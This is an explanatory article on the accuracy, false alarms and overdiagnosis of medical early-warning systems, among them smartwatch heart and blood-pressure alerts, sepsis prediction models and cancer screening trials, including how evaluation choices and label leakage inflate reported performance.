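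Koumpouras (2026), in *Η AI της Google απογειώνει τα smartwatches*, reports that a Google model described in *Nature* detected 65.8% of hypertension cases from watch signals, compared with 41% for Apple's. Caridi (2026), in *Uno smartwatch al polso per scovare l'ipertensione*, describes the Google model's accuracy as comparable to measurements in a clinic. But the higher sensitivity could come from a lower threshold, which would also produce more false alarms. In a group where 30% have hypertension, the model's PPV would be 79% with Apple's specificity and 53% with a specificity of 75%.

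McGill's system for predicting inflammation has had a much smaller test, in which 55 healthy adults wore the devices for seven days before a flu vaccine and five days after it. McGill University says that the system also flagged four participants with COVID-19 before they had symptoms or a positive test. That is encouraging, but the announcement doesn't report the system's specificity. If 2% of wearers had such inflammation in an ordinary week, the reported sensitivity of about 90% would give a PPV of 16% at a weekly specificity of 90%, and 65% at a specificity of 99%.

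A study of this size can't establish a low false-alarm rate. The participants contributed 385 person-days before the vaccine. Even if none of those days had produced a false alarm, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.8% a day. At that rate, if false alarms on different days were independent, 94% of healthy wearers would get at least one within a year.

### What follows a false alarm

In a hospital, false alarms take up staff time. At the threshold Dutta and colleagues chose for Sepsis-3, the model flagged 21% of visits, and roughly 37,000 of those flags would have been false over five and a half months. That is about 25 false alarms a day at each hospital. If a nurse spent ten minutes on each, a hospital would use about four hours of nursing time a day on patients who weren't going to have sepsis, before counting blood tests or antibiotics. Staff who see this many false alarms may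 also start to ignore the correct ones.

The health service or insurer usually pays for the follow-up after a watch notification. Johnson and colleagues calculate that if 0.8% of the world's 560 million users of such watches got a notification and each wore a patch for a week, clinics would have 31 million days of ECG to read. If a third of the patches showed atrial fibrillation, about three million people would have worn one without getting a definite answer.

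Johnson and colleagues worry that this would take monitors and staff away from people who have had a stroke, many of whom get less monitoring than guidelines recommend. Their argument doesn't depend on false alarms alone, because finding atrial fibrillation matters more for stroke patients, who are at much higher risk of another stroke. This is so although a week of patch monitoring finds it in about a third of notified wearers who return a patch, compared with 15–24% of stroke patients in the studies they cite.

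There is less evidence about anxiety. The case of repeated emergency visits that USC cites shows that serious distress can happen, but not how often. In the McGill study, some participants without inflammation reported symptoms, which the researchers attributed to the *nocebo* effect, in which people feel ill because they expect to. A false alert could plausibly cause symptoms in the same way. Since about four in five people notified in the Apple and Fitbit studies never returned a patch, many of them may never have learned whether the worrying alert was correct.

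### Ways to reduce false alarms

One method is to compare each person's readings with her own past readings instead of other people's. A resting pulse of 75 is ordinary for most people but may be a warning sign in someone whose pulse is usually 55. *Early Detection of Infectious Diseases Using Wearable Sensor Data* (López-Vizcaíno, 2026) reports that measuring changes from a personal baseline worked much better than using raw readings in data from 435 Fitbit users. The best version flagged infections about 5.5 days before diagnosis, with an F1 score (a combined measure of PPV and sensitivity) of 0.78. A version based on steps and sleep gave earlier warnings but had a lower F1 score of 0.75.

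Personal baselines take time to build, so a new wearer or a patient who has just arrived in hospital doesn't have one. They also work badly for long-standing conditions. If someone has had high blood pressure for ten years, her baseline already includes it, so her high readings won't look unusual.

Another method is to send an alert only if the signal persists. The Apple Heart Study's software checked the pulse for one minute every two hours. After an irregular reading it checked every 15 minutes, and it sent a notification only when five out of six readings were irregular. If each reading had a 10% chance of wrongly looking irregular, and the errors were independent, five or more out of six would be wrong only about once in 18,000 sets. A watch that recognised 90% of true irregular readings would still notify 89% of wearers whose atrial fibrillation lasted through all six readings.

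Requiring five readings 15 minutes apart makes shorter episodes easier to miss, because the atrial fibrillation usually has to last at least an hour. Johnson and colleagues put the minimum at an hour and a quarter of continuous atrial fibrillation, and they expect the watches to miss many episodes shorter than a few hours. In the Fitbit study, only 68% of people whose patch showed atrial fibrillation got a notification while it was happening. The rest may have been missed because they were moving or the episode was short.

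Waiting is a bigger drawback for sepsis. Among the cases Epic's model flagged in advance at the Boston hospitals, the median lead time was two hours. Requiring four high scores in a row, at 15-minute intervals, would use up 45 minutes of that. It might not remove many false alarms either, because all four scores would be based on the same data if nobody took new measurements in that time.

A second test works best when it makes different mistakes from the first. Many watches can record an ECG when the wearer touches the case, using electrical contacts instead of the light sensor that triggers the notifications. *Intelligent Real-Time Healthcare and Biomedical Monitoring Systems* cites a pooled analysis of 11 studies in which the Apple Watch's ECG had 94.8% sensitivity and 95% specificity for atrial fibrillation. If a notification has a one-in-three chance of being right, a positive ECG would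 raise that to about 90%, provided the two tests' errors are independent. But the wearer has to take the ECG while the irregular rhythm lasts, and may need more than one attempt. In one study covered by *Diagnostic Accuracy of Wearable ECG Devices for Atrial Fibrillation and ST-Segment Changes*, the watch couldn't classify 28% of first recordings. Sensitivity was 95% when patients could try again but 66% when the researchers counted unreadable recordings as wrong.

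For blood pressure, the second test is a cuff reading. Apple asks people who get an alert to measure their blood pressure at home for seven days, a delay that matters little because hypertension does its damage over years. Adam Bress recommends a careful cuff reading in the clinic first, followed by home or all-day monitoring. Confirming alerts this way removes most of the harm from false alarms, but it doesn't help the 59% of people with undiagnosed hypertension who never get an alert.

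Hospitals can also mute further alerts for some hours after the first. Wong and colleagues found that an eight-hour mute greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of the remaining ones were still false. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting, the AUROC for individual predictions fell from 0.62 to 0.53, close to guessing. Patients who later developed sepsis had often set off a false alarm earlier in their stay, and the mute then blocked alerts during the hours when a warning could have helped.

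## Estimating overdiagnosis

Overdiagnosis is the correct detection of a condition that would never have harmed the person. A second test can reveal a false alarm, but it confirms an overdiagnosed cancer or irregular heart rhythm because the condition is present.

Nobody can tell which individuals were overdiagnosed. Suppose a surgeon removes a small tumour from a man of 68, who dies of a heart attack at 80. The operation may have saved his life if the tumour would have caused symptoms at 75, but he didn't need it if they would have started at 85. The surgeon can't find out which, because the tumour is gone. *Estimating lead time and overdiagnosis in cancer screening programmes* defines a person as overdiagnosed if the lead time, from detection to when symptoms would have appeared, is longer than the time he had left to live. Researchers can use this definition to estimate how many people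 in a group were overdiagnosed.

### Why longer survival proves nothing

People whose disease was found early usually survive longer after diagnosis than people who went to a doctor with symptoms, and this would be true even if early detection helped nobody.

Suppose a cancer will kill a woman at 70 whatever doctors do. If she notices a lump at 67, she lives three years after her diagnosis. If a scan finds the cancer at 63, she lives seven years after her diagnosis and counts as a five-year survivor, though she still dies at 70. This is called *lead-time bias*. The same bias can occur in a hospital on a smaller scale. If survival is measured from the alert, an alert that comes six hours earlier adds six hours to every patient's recorded survival.

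*Length bias* arises because scans are more likely to find slow diseases, which stay detectable for longer before symptoms. Suppose that each year 100 people develop a slow cancer, which a scan can detect for four years before symptoms, and 100 develop a fast one, which it can detect for only six months. On any given day, 400 people have a detectable slow cancer and 50 have a detectable fast one. Suppose also that 90% of people with the slow cancer and 30% of those with the fast one live five years after symptoms would have appeared. The five-year survival rate is then 83% for people whose cancers a scan finds that day and 60% for those whose cancers are found through symptoms, even though the scan hasn't changed anyone's treatment.

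Overdiagnosis inflates survival rates. If 60 of 100 patients die of a cancer, survival is 40%. Including another 100 people whose cancers would never have harmed them raises survival to 70%, with the same 60 deaths.

The remedy for all three problems is to randomly assign people to screening or no screening and compare deaths between the groups, counting everyone, diagnosed or not. Length bias should be smaller with an always-on monitor than with a yearly scan, because the monitor can catch conditions that progress quickly as well as slow ones. But it also catches brief events that would have ended without anyone noticing.

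### Counting diagnoses after screening stops

The same kind of trial can also measure overdiagnosis. Screening finds some cancers earlier, so at first the screened group has many more diagnoses. Once screening stops, the unscreened group should catch up as its cancers cause symptoms. Any permanent gap in diagnoses is overdiagnosis. *Quantifying Overdiagnosis for Multicancer Detection Tests* calls this design a stop-screen trial and divides the remaining gap by the number of cancers that screening found.

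Here is an invented trial with 10,000 people in each group, in which screening found 60 cancers.

| Time of count | All cancers, screened group | All cancers, unscreened group | Excess | Excess as share of the 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When screening stops | 63 | 20 | 43 | 72% |
| 10 years later | 68 | 46 | 22 | 37% |
| 20 years later | 70 | 62 | 8 | 13% |

The best estimate is that 8 of the 60 people, or 13%, were overdiagnosed. Counting the excess when screening stopped would have given 72%, which is too high because most of the excess at that point was early diagnosis rather than overdiagnosis.

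A British prostate cancer trial called CAP shows the same pattern. Between 2001 and 2007, researchers randomly assigned general practices either to invite men for a single PSA test, which measures a blood protein that prostate cancer often raises, or to carry on as usual. *Evaluating the Impact of Age on Prostate Cancer Overdiagnosis* (Brentnall, Rebolj and colleagues, 2026) uses the results to estimate overdiagnosis. The test led to a cancer diagnosis in 1.19% of the invited men. After five years, the excess of diagnoses among invited men compared with the others equalled about 80% of the cancers found by the test, and after ten years it equalled 40%. After 15 years, 7.08% of the invited men and 6.94% of the others had a diagnosis. That excess of 0.14 percentage points equalled 11.7% of the cancers found by the test (95% confidence interval 0% to 26.7%).

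That figure leaves out men who died of something else before their cancer would have caused symptoms. When Brentnall and colleagues included English death rates, the estimate was 16% for men whose cancer was found at 50, 32% at 70 and 58% at 80. A finding that is worth having at 50 may therefore be mostly harmful at 80, even if the test is equally accurate at both ages.

The estimates could be wrong in either direction. Between 10% and 15% of men in the comparison group had PSA tests anyway during the first ten years, which would hide some overdiagnosis. An extreme correction for this raises the 11.7% estimate to 20.1%. But the gap may keep closing after 15 years, which would lower the estimate. Repeated tests would probably overdiagnose somewhat more than a single test because they catch cancers at an earlier stage of growth, and the same concern applies to a device that tests all the time.

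Published estimates for other programmes vary widely. *Overdiagnosis in breast cancer screening* reports a range from under 5% to around 50%. This is partly because no breast trial has both kept its comparison group unscreened and followed everyone for long enough. Researchers usually have to compare national cancer rates before and after screening began, then guess how much of the rise is due to earlier diagnosis (lead time). *Complexities in the estimation of overdiagnosis in breast cancer screening* shows how much this guess affects the estimate. In Swedish women aged 50–59, the uncorrected excess in cancer rates was 69%. One correction for lead time reduced it to 54% and a more detailed one to 39%. Overdiagnosis may not account for most of the remaining 39%.

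Estimates also differ because researchers divide by different numbers. In the invented trial, the 8 extra cancers can correctly be reported as 13% of the cancers found by screening, 11% of all cancers in the screened group or 0.08% of the people invited. To compare two estimates, a reader needs to know how long follow-up lasted after the last test, how old the people were and what the researchers divided by.

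### Neuroblastoma, thyroid cancer and prostate cancer

Neuroblastoma, a cancer of nerve tissue in young children, releases chemicals into the urine, so testing a wet nappy can find it early. Many of these tumours in infants shrink without treatment, but doctors didn't know how many when Japan began screening babies in the 1980s.

Freimut Schilling and colleagues tested neuroblastoma screening in Germany and published the results in 2002. Six states offered screening at about one year of age, and almost 1.5 million children took part. The researchers compared them with 2.1 million children in other states. Screening found 149 neuroblastomas, and 3 of those children died. Of the 55 children whose tumours the test had missed, 14 died. Survival was 98% in the first group and 75% in the second, which, judged by survival alone, makes screening appear very effective.

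Screening for neuroblastoma in Germany did not reduce the rate of widespread disease (3.7 per 100,000 children in the screened group and 3.8 in the states without screening) or the death rate (1.3 and 1.2). The researchers estimated that about 7 children per 100,000 screened were overdiagnosed, or roughly two thirds of the 149 cases that screening detected. Treatment can include surgery and chemotherapy, so some children went through serious treatment for tumors that would never have harmed them.

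In South Korea, optional ultrasound scans led to overdiagnosis of thyroid cancer. After the government started a national programme in 1999 to screen for several other cancers, clinics offered to scan the thyroid, a gland in the neck, for a small extra fee. Hyeong Sik Ahn, Hyun Jung Kim and Gilbert Welch reported in 2014 that the rate of thyroid cancer diagnoses had risen 15-fold between 1993 and 2011, while the death rate stayed flat. Doctors diagnosed more than 40,000 people in 2011, but only 300 to 400 people a year died of the disease. Nearly all the patients had surgery. Most had the whole gland removed and needed hormone tablets for life, and about 2% were left with paralysed vocal cords.

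Korea had no comparison group, so a real epidemic could in principle have occurred, with better treatment preventing the extra deaths. But treatment would have had to improve at almost exactly the same rate as the disease became more common. After a group of doctors publicly discouraged thyroid scans in 2014, thyroid operations fell by about a third within a year, which an epidemic wouldn't explain.

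Prostate screening is a harder case because it does save lives. *European Study of Prostate Cancer Screening* (Roobol, de Vos and colleagues, 2025) reports 23 years of follow-up from a trial in eight countries that randomly assigned 162,236 men aged 55 to 69 either to an offer of repeated PSA tests or to no invitation. Deaths from prostate cancer were 13% lower in the screening group (95% confidence interval 5% to 20%), and diagnoses were 30% higher. Sensible Medicine's *The PSA Screening Test and Humility* reports that 1.4% of the screening group died of prostate cancer, compared with 1.6% of the others, and that there were 27 extra diagnoses per 1,000 men. Screening roughly doubled the number of low-risk cancers found.

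For every 1,000 men invited, screening prevented about two deaths and added 27 diagnoses. The number of extra diagnoses per death prevented fell from 18 at 16 years to 12 at 23 years. Some of the 27 would probably have been made later without screening. Brentnall and colleagues note that in a recent analysis of this trial, half the men had been followed for no more than eight years since their last test.

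Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on what doctors do after the diagnosis. Surgery or radiation can leave a man incontinent or impotent, but doctors can now watch a low-risk prostate cancer and treat it only if it grows. In 2021, only about 8% of men with low-risk cancer in England and Wales had surgery or radiation. Watching prevents much of the physical harm from overdiagnosis, but it doesn't prevent overdiagnosis itself, and some men find it frightening.

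### The LOOP trial of implanted heart monitors

The closest trial to always-on monitoring is LOOP, in which Danish doctors implanted heart monitors under the skin to look for atrial fibrillation. This condition can let clots form in the heart and travel to the brain, and people who have it are about five times as likely to have a stroke. The case for screening seemed strong because anticoagulants, which make blood less likely to clot, greatly reduce that risk in patients diagnosed through ordinary care.

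*Implantable loop recorder detection of atrial fibrillation to prevent stroke* (Svendsen, Diederichsen and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial of 6,004 people aged 70 to 90 who had no known atrial fibrillation but had another risk factor for stroke, usually high blood pressure. The researchers randomly assigned 1,501 people to receive an implanted heart monitor and 4,503 to usual care. The monitor recorded continuously for a median of 39 months, and a doctor reviewed its transmissions every day. If an episode of fibrillation lasted six minutes or more, the researchers contacted the person and recommended an anticoagulant. They followed participants for a median of more than five years and lost track of nobody.

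| | Monitor | Usual care | Difference per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation diagnosed | 31.8% | 12.2% | 196 more |
| Started an anticoagulant | 29.7% | 13.1% | 165 more |
| Stroke, or a clot blocking another artery | 4.5% | 5.6% | 11 fewer |
| Major bleeding | 4.3% | 3.5% | 9 more |
| Died from any cause | 11.2% | 11.3% | almost none |

The first two differences are clear, but chance could explain the others. The rate of strokes and clots was 20% lower with the monitor (95% confidence interval, 39% lower to 5% higher). For major bleeding, the interval ran from 5% lower to 69% higher.

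Applying the stop-screen method to these figures gives an excess of 62% of the fibrillation diagnosed in the monitored group. This is an upper estimate because diagnoses under usual care were still catching up, with about half made after the third year. The comparison with cancer is also imperfect. Fibrillation matters mainly as a risk factor for stroke, so treatment could still have benefited a person whose fibrillation would otherwise never have been found. The number of strokes is therefore more informative than the number of diagnoses.

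So much extra treatment prevented so few strokes partly because the monitor picked up brief episodes. According to *Age and Sex Specific Prevalence of Clinical and Screen-Detected Atrial Fibrillation*, only 6% of the monitored group ever had an episode longer than 24 hours. Svendsen and colleagues cite earlier research in which stroke risk rose significantly only with episodes about that long. Their six-minute rule may have put many people who had little to gain on anticoagulants.

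Many strokes are also unrelated to fibrillation. Diederichsen, Frederiksen and colleagues (2022) classified the trial's strokes caused by blocked arteries in a later analysis, *Severity and Etiology of Incident Stroke in Patients Screened for Atrial Fibrillation*. They traced 40% to disease of small vessels in the brain and only 14% to clots from the heart, though they couldn't determine the source of another 25%. Even a perfect search for fibrillation would not have prevented most of these strokes. Seventeen people in the monitored group had a stroke or clot after the monitor detected their fibrillation, and 15 of them had already started an anticoagulant.

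Supporters of screening can fairly argue that the trial was too small. Svendsen and colleagues designed it to detect a 35% reduction in strokes and clots, and they expected doctors to find fibrillation in 3% of the usual-care group, but doctors found it in 12%. If the observed difference is real, monitoring 62 people for six years would prevent one stroke or clot, a benefit many patients would consider worthwhile. Disabling or fatal strokes were 31% less common with the monitor, though this could also be due to chance.

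Two other results look more favourable but are weaker evidence. When the researchers stopped counting people once they gave up the monitor early, the reduction grew to 30% and became statistically significant. But people who give up a monitor may differ in health from those who keep it, so the comparison is no longer fully random. Strokes were about half as common with the monitor among people with the highest blood pressure, but this was one of many subgroups, and the researchers say the result should only suggest ideas for further research.

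The monitors, which were meant to detect atrial fibrillation, also detected abnormally slow heart rhythms. *Prevalence and Prognostic Significance of Bradyarrhythmias in Patients Screened for Atrial Fibrillation* (Diederichsen, Xing and colleagues, 2023) reports that doctors diagnosed slow rhythms in 20.8% of the monitored group and 3.8% of the usual-care group. Four in five of the monitored people with a slow rhythm had no symptoms. Doctors implanted pacemakers in 4.5% of the monitored group and 2.9% of the usual-care group, or about 15 extra operations per 1,000 people. Monitoring did not clearly reduce fainting, and sudden deaths were about as common in both groups. An evaluation that counted only fibrillation and strokes would have left out the extra operations.

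Less intensive screening has had slightly better results. *Screening for atrial fibrillation* (Svennberg and Braunschweig, 2021) describes STROKESTOP, a Swedish trial with 28,768 people aged 75 or 76. The researchers invited half to record a short ECG with a handheld device twice a day for two weeks, and 51% of those invited took part. A combined count of strokes, clots, serious bleeds and deaths was 4% lower in the invited group (95% confidence interval 0% to 8%). Brief checks mostly catch people who are in fibrillation much of the time, and these people probably have more to gain from treatment. But STROKESTOP was almost five times as large as LOOP and counted deaths from any cause, so the two results don't prove that checking less often works better.

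### Treating fibrillation that a device has found

LOOP tested monitoring and treatment together. Two later trials tested the treatment alone, in people whose pacemakers or other implanted devices had already recorded short episodes.

In the NOAH-AFNET 6 trial, Paulus Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) gave 2,536 people aged 65 or over either the anticoagulant edoxaban or a placebo. They stopped the trial early because of safety concerns and because it was unlikely to show a benefit. Strokes, clots and deaths from heart or artery disease occurred at 3.2% a year with edoxaban and 4.0% with placebo, a difference that could be due to chance. Major bleeding or death from any cause occurred at 5.9% a year with edoxaban and 4.5% with placebo. In *Anticoagulation-Associated Bleeding in Patients Screened for Atrial Fibrillation versus Usual Care*, Kongebro, Diederichsen and colleagues (2024) take the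 trial to mean that doctors shouldn't treat every case of this kind of fibrillation.

ARTESiA, which Jeff Healey and colleagues published soon afterwards, was larger and lasted longer. It compared the anticoagulant apixaban with aspirin in 4,012 people whose longest episode had lasted between six minutes and 24 hours. Apixaban reduced strokes and clots by 37%, from 1.24% to 0.78% a year. Among people taking the drugs, it raised major bleeding from 0.94% to 1.71% a year. For every 1,000 people treated with apixaban for a year, about five fewer had a stroke or clot and about eight more had a major bleed. A stroke usually does more lasting damage than a bleed, so patients could reasonably either take the drug or refuse it.

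The two trials' results are compatible. Anticoagulants probably prevent some strokes in people with short episodes, but these people's risk without treatment is only about 1% a year, so treatment can't reduce it by much. The benefit of an alert therefore depends on the wearer's other risk factors. None of these trials included young, healthy watch owners, whose risk of stroke is much lower. Watches may lead to less unnecessary treatment than LOOP's implants, because they miss many of the short episodes that led to treatment in LOOP.

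### AI-supported mammography

AI can find more cancers in the same images, so it may increase both the benefit of screening and overdiagnosis. The best evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial with 105,934 women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compared the usual reading of each mammogram by two radiologists with a system in which AI assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and highlighted suspicious areas. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds after a mammogram that seemed normal, were 12% less common with AI (95% confidence interval from 35% less common to 18% more common).

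ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports that screening found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. The AI group then had 82 interval cancers, against 93 in the other group, so it had 65 more cancers in total after two years. If AI only found these cancers earlier, the other group should catch up at later screening rounds. If all 65 were overdiagnosed, they would make up 19% of the cancers that screening found with AI. Two years of follow-up can't show how many of them were overdiagnosed.

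Overdiagnosis also inflates measured sensitivity, because every overdiagnosed cancer counts as a correct detection. Without the 65 extra cancers, sensitivity with AI would be 77%, much closer to the 74% without AI.

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, is more confident. It argues that the extra cancers suggest a real benefit because most were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Their invasiveness supports this, since the earliest growths, still confined to the milk ducts, are more likely to stay harmless. But overdiagnosed cancers would usually also be small and not have spread. A fall in dangerous cancers would be better evidence, because overdiagnosis can't produce one. There were 38 large interval cancers with AI and 48 without, and 43 of the more aggressive types with AI and 59 without. Both differences are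 promising but small enough to be due to chance.

The MASAI trial can't measure how much overdiagnosis ordinary mammography causes, because both groups had mammograms. It can only show whether AI adds to it, and that will take several more rounds of screening.

AI can also select women for a more sensitive test, which is closer to what a warning system does. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports on ScreenTrustMRI, a trial of women with a normal mammogram but a high AI risk score. Among those who had an additional MRI, the rate of "early detection failure" was less than a fifth of the rate among the others. This is a large effect on how early doctors find cancer, but it doesn't measure deaths or unnecessary treatment. AuntMinnie's *Screening breast MRI may be considered for high-risk women* (2026) describes a study in which MRI found more early-stage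 cancers than mammography in high-risk women but did not reduce the rate of advanced ones. Overdiagnosis would produce that pattern, but so would follow-up that was too short.

### Blood tests for many cancers

Multi-cancer blood tests look for traces that many kinds of tumour release into the blood. The largest trial, NHS-Galleri, enrolled more than 142,000 people aged 50 to 77 in England and took blood from them three times, about a year apart. Half had their samples tested for cancer in addition to the usual screening. The aim was to reduce the number of cancers diagnosed late, at stages 3 and 4, when treatment is less likely to cure them.

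The first full results of the NHS-Galleri trial, presented in May 2026, showed no reduction in late-stage diagnoses. LabMedica's *GRAIL Presents Full Results from NHS-Galleri Trial at ASCO 2026* (2026) reports a rate 1.03 times that of the comparison group (95% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.14). Stage 4 diagnoses of 12 types of cancer that tend to grow quickly fell by 9% in the first round of screening, 22% in the second and 26% in the third. Stage 3 diagnoses rose, especially in the first round, and diagnoses at stages 1 and 2 were 16% higher.

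The researchers hope that the test is catching at stage 3 some cancers that would otherwise have reached stage 4. The larger falls in later rounds fit that explanation, and for many cancers the earlier diagnosis would matter to patients. It would matter less if treatment worked no better at stage 3 and patients only learned of their illness sooner. The extra early-stage cancers could likewise be ones that would have progressed to a late stage or tumours that would never have caused symptoms.

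The researchers plan to add another 12 months of data and, in a few years, compare deaths. Estimating overdiagnosis may take longer. *Quantifying Overdiagnosis for Multicancer Detection Tests* argues that a stop-screen trial needs too much follow-up to be practical for these tests, and proposes a new method. Health services may have to decide whether to offer the test before anyone knows how many of the extra cancers needed treatment.

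## Checking what the model predicts and how early

A hospital warning system reads records that doctors and nurses write while caring for patients. Unlike a mammogram, which looks the same whatever the radiologist already suspects, these records reflect the staff's suspicions as well as the patient's illness. A model can reach a high AUROC by detecting those suspicions. It will then rank patients correctly, but most of its correct alerts will be about people whom a doctor is already treating.

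### Label leakage

A hypothetical patient's timeline illustrates the problem. The system sends an alert when the patient's score is 6 or higher.

| Time | What happens | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | She arrives with a cough and a slight fever | 2 |
| 10:00 | A doctor suspects sepsis and orders a lactate test and blood cultures | 3 |
| 11:00 | The doctor orders antibiotics | 5 |
| 11:15 | The system sends an alert | 9 |
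| 13:00 | Her blood results and falling blood pressure meet the definition of sepsis | 14 |

Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen, and blood cultures test for bacteria. The alert had a lead time of 1 hour 45 minutes, counting back from 13:00, but it came 1 hour 15 minutes after the doctor suspected sepsis. The score jumped at 11:15 because the model's input included her antibiotic order.

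*Label leakage* occurs when a model uses data that exist only because someone already suspected or treated the event. Antibiotic orders are the obvious source. Even a normal lactate result can leak information, because clinicians often order the test only when they are worried. The patients who most need a warning system are the ones nobody suspects, and a model that relies on leakage will give them low scores because nobody has ordered tests or treatment for them.

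### Epic's first model before staff had acted

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much the accuracy of Epic's first model depended on late scores. Their data covered 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between 2018 and 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. For each stay, they took the highest score up to a cut-off time, then moved the cut-off earlier. They treated an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a lactate test or blood cultures as a sign that staff suspected sepsis.

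| Scores counted | AUROC | PPV | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any such order | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

The top row includes scores from patients who already had sepsis, which can make the model look better than it is. In the bottom row, the AUROC is slightly worse than guessing. The PPV is about the same as the base rate, so an alert at that stage did not help staff predict whether the patient would develop sepsis. The fall in sensitivity means the model flagged about three quarters of its true positives only after staff had ordered something or the patient had met the criteria.

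The cut-off matters so much because, in 85% of the stays with sepsis, staff placed at least one of those orders before the patient met the criteria.

Kamran and colleagues also reported results separately for the two kinds of order. The AUROC was 0.49 before the first diagnostic test and 0.55 before the first order for antibiotics or fluids, so the model was barely better than guessing even with the more generous cut-off. The second cut-off matters because ordering a lactate test doesn't necessarily mean that a clinician has recognised sepsis. In this study 38% of the lactate orders came from an order set, a standard bundle of tests, and an alert after a routine test might still bring antibiotics forward.

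The researchers caution that early scores are based on less data. Patients with sepsis had a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders on record at the first sign of suspicion and 79 by the time they met the criteria. Any model would do worse with so little data, whether or not it relied on leakage. When the researchers divided patients into five groups by the amount of data available, the model did worse before treatment in every group, though the gap narrowed as the data increased.

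They also built a simple model that ignored doctors' orders and used vital signs, nursing scores, background details and past visits. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 before patients met the sepsis criteria to 0.51 before treatment, while the AUROC of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. On a rough reading, having less data and a harder task explains 0.09 of the 0.15 drop in Epic's model, and its reliance on orders explains the rest. Both matter to a buyer, because an alert that comes before anyone suspects sepsis has to work with early data.

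### Tests of the second version

The performance of Epic's second version drops much less with an earlier cut-off. When Wong and colleagues moved the cut-off back to the first order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures at four health systems, the AUROC range fell only from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90.

Lead times shrank more than accuracy did. At Oregon Health & Science University, correct alerts came a median of 10.3 hours before the patient met the criteria but only 3.4 hours before the first sign that clinicians had recognised sepsis. At least a quarter of these alerts gave essentially no lead time. At Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, the median fell from 1.9 hours to 1.4, and at Michigan it hardly changed, from 7.3 hours to 7.1.

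This is good evidence that the newer model detects something before staff act, but staff saw its alerts during the study. The Sepsis-3 definition includes cultures and antibiotics, so an alert that prompts a doctor to order them can help the patient meet the definition, and the alert is then counted as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this, but they found no rise in recorded sepsis after the switch, and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the first version, so the effect was probably small.

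Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by hiding the alerts, then applied Kamran and colleagues' method. Under Sepsis-3, the AUROC didn't fall from 0.89 when they removed scores that came after an order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics. This is a weak test because they set the onset of Sepsis-3 at the first culture or antibiotic, which left few later scores to remove. Lactate isn't part of how they set the onset, and removing scores after the first lactate order lowered the AUROC to 0.75.

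Part of that fall may reflect a change in which patients remained in the comparison. A separate measure of precision, which tends to rise when a larger share of patients have sepsis, went up from 0.24 to 0.38. Even so, 0.75 is probably a fairer guide than 0.89 to how well the model sorts patients before staff start investigating.

### Three ways to score one model

A published AUROC also depends on which of a patient's many scores the researchers count. In *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, Do and colleagues (2026) trained a model on US intensive care records and applied it unchanged to 40,132 intensive care admissions in Berlin. The AUROC was 0.84 on the US data and 0.67 on the Berlin data. They then scored the same model in other ways.

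Those two figures come from *continuous evaluation*, which counts every hourly score and checks whether sepsis began within the next six hours. This method is closest to what a nurse faces, since she needs to know what an alert means when it appears.

*Fixed-horizon evaluation* uses one score per patient, taken at a set interval before sepsis began, such as six hours. It is useful for measuring how early a model can predict sepsis, but ward staff can't use a model this way because they don't know in advance when sepsis will begin. Compared with continuous evaluation, it gave a lower AUROC in Berlin (0.61) and a slightly higher one on the US data.

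*Peak-score evaluation* uses each patient's highest score before onset to show whether the system would ever have sent an alert. Kamran and colleagues used this method, which suits a watch list better than repeated alerts.

Patients who never develop sepsis have no onset time, so researchers must choose where their records end. If they choose discharge, fixed-horizon evaluation compares someone six hours from sepsis with someone six hours from going home, who is usually stable and easy to identify as low-risk. Do and colleagues also tried *onset matching*, which assigns each patient without sepsis an end point taken from a patient with it. This lowered the fixed-horizon AUROC by 0.14 on the US data.

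Peak scores have a different problem because the highest of many scores tends to be higher than the highest of a few. Suppose a useless model produces a random score every hour. A patient with sepsis has 6 scores before onset, and a patient without it has 72 before discharge. Each of the 78 scores is equally likely to be the highest, so the patient without sepsis has the higher peak 92% of the time, and the AUROC is 0.08 instead of 0.5. The effect is much smaller with real patients because each patient's scores resemble one another. In Berlin, onset matching raised the peak-score AUROC by 0.08.

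This may help explain why Epic's first model scored below 0.5 in Kamran and colleagues' study. Half the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours of admission, while stays without sepsis lasted a median of 86 hours, which gave those patients more time to reach a high score by chance. Their longer stays don't explain the model's low sensitivity, which depends only on patients who had sepsis.

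The bias can also make a system look better. At the Boston hospitals where Tuttle and colleagues tested Epic's second version, the median stay was 4.7 hours without sepsis and 6.8 days with it. For patients who developed sepsis, they took the highest score in the eight hours beforehand, and for everyone else, the highest score of the whole stay. Many patients without sepsis went home before the system had much chance to raise a false alarm, and false alarms more than eight hours before sepsis didn't count. This method gave an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.62 when the researchers evaluated individual predictions over time. Anyone reading a peak-score result therefore needs to know how long the system scored each group.

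Do and colleagues also checked how well their model predicted sepsis up to 100 hours ahead. A model that detects developing sepsis should do little better than guessing that early. Its accuracy fell towards that level on the Berlin data but stayed higher on the US data, possibly because the model had learned to recognise generally sick patients or the habits of the hospital that supplied the records. Buyers can ask for the same check, because a sepsis model that seems to work four days ahead is probably detecting something other than developing sepsis.

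### When sepsis begins

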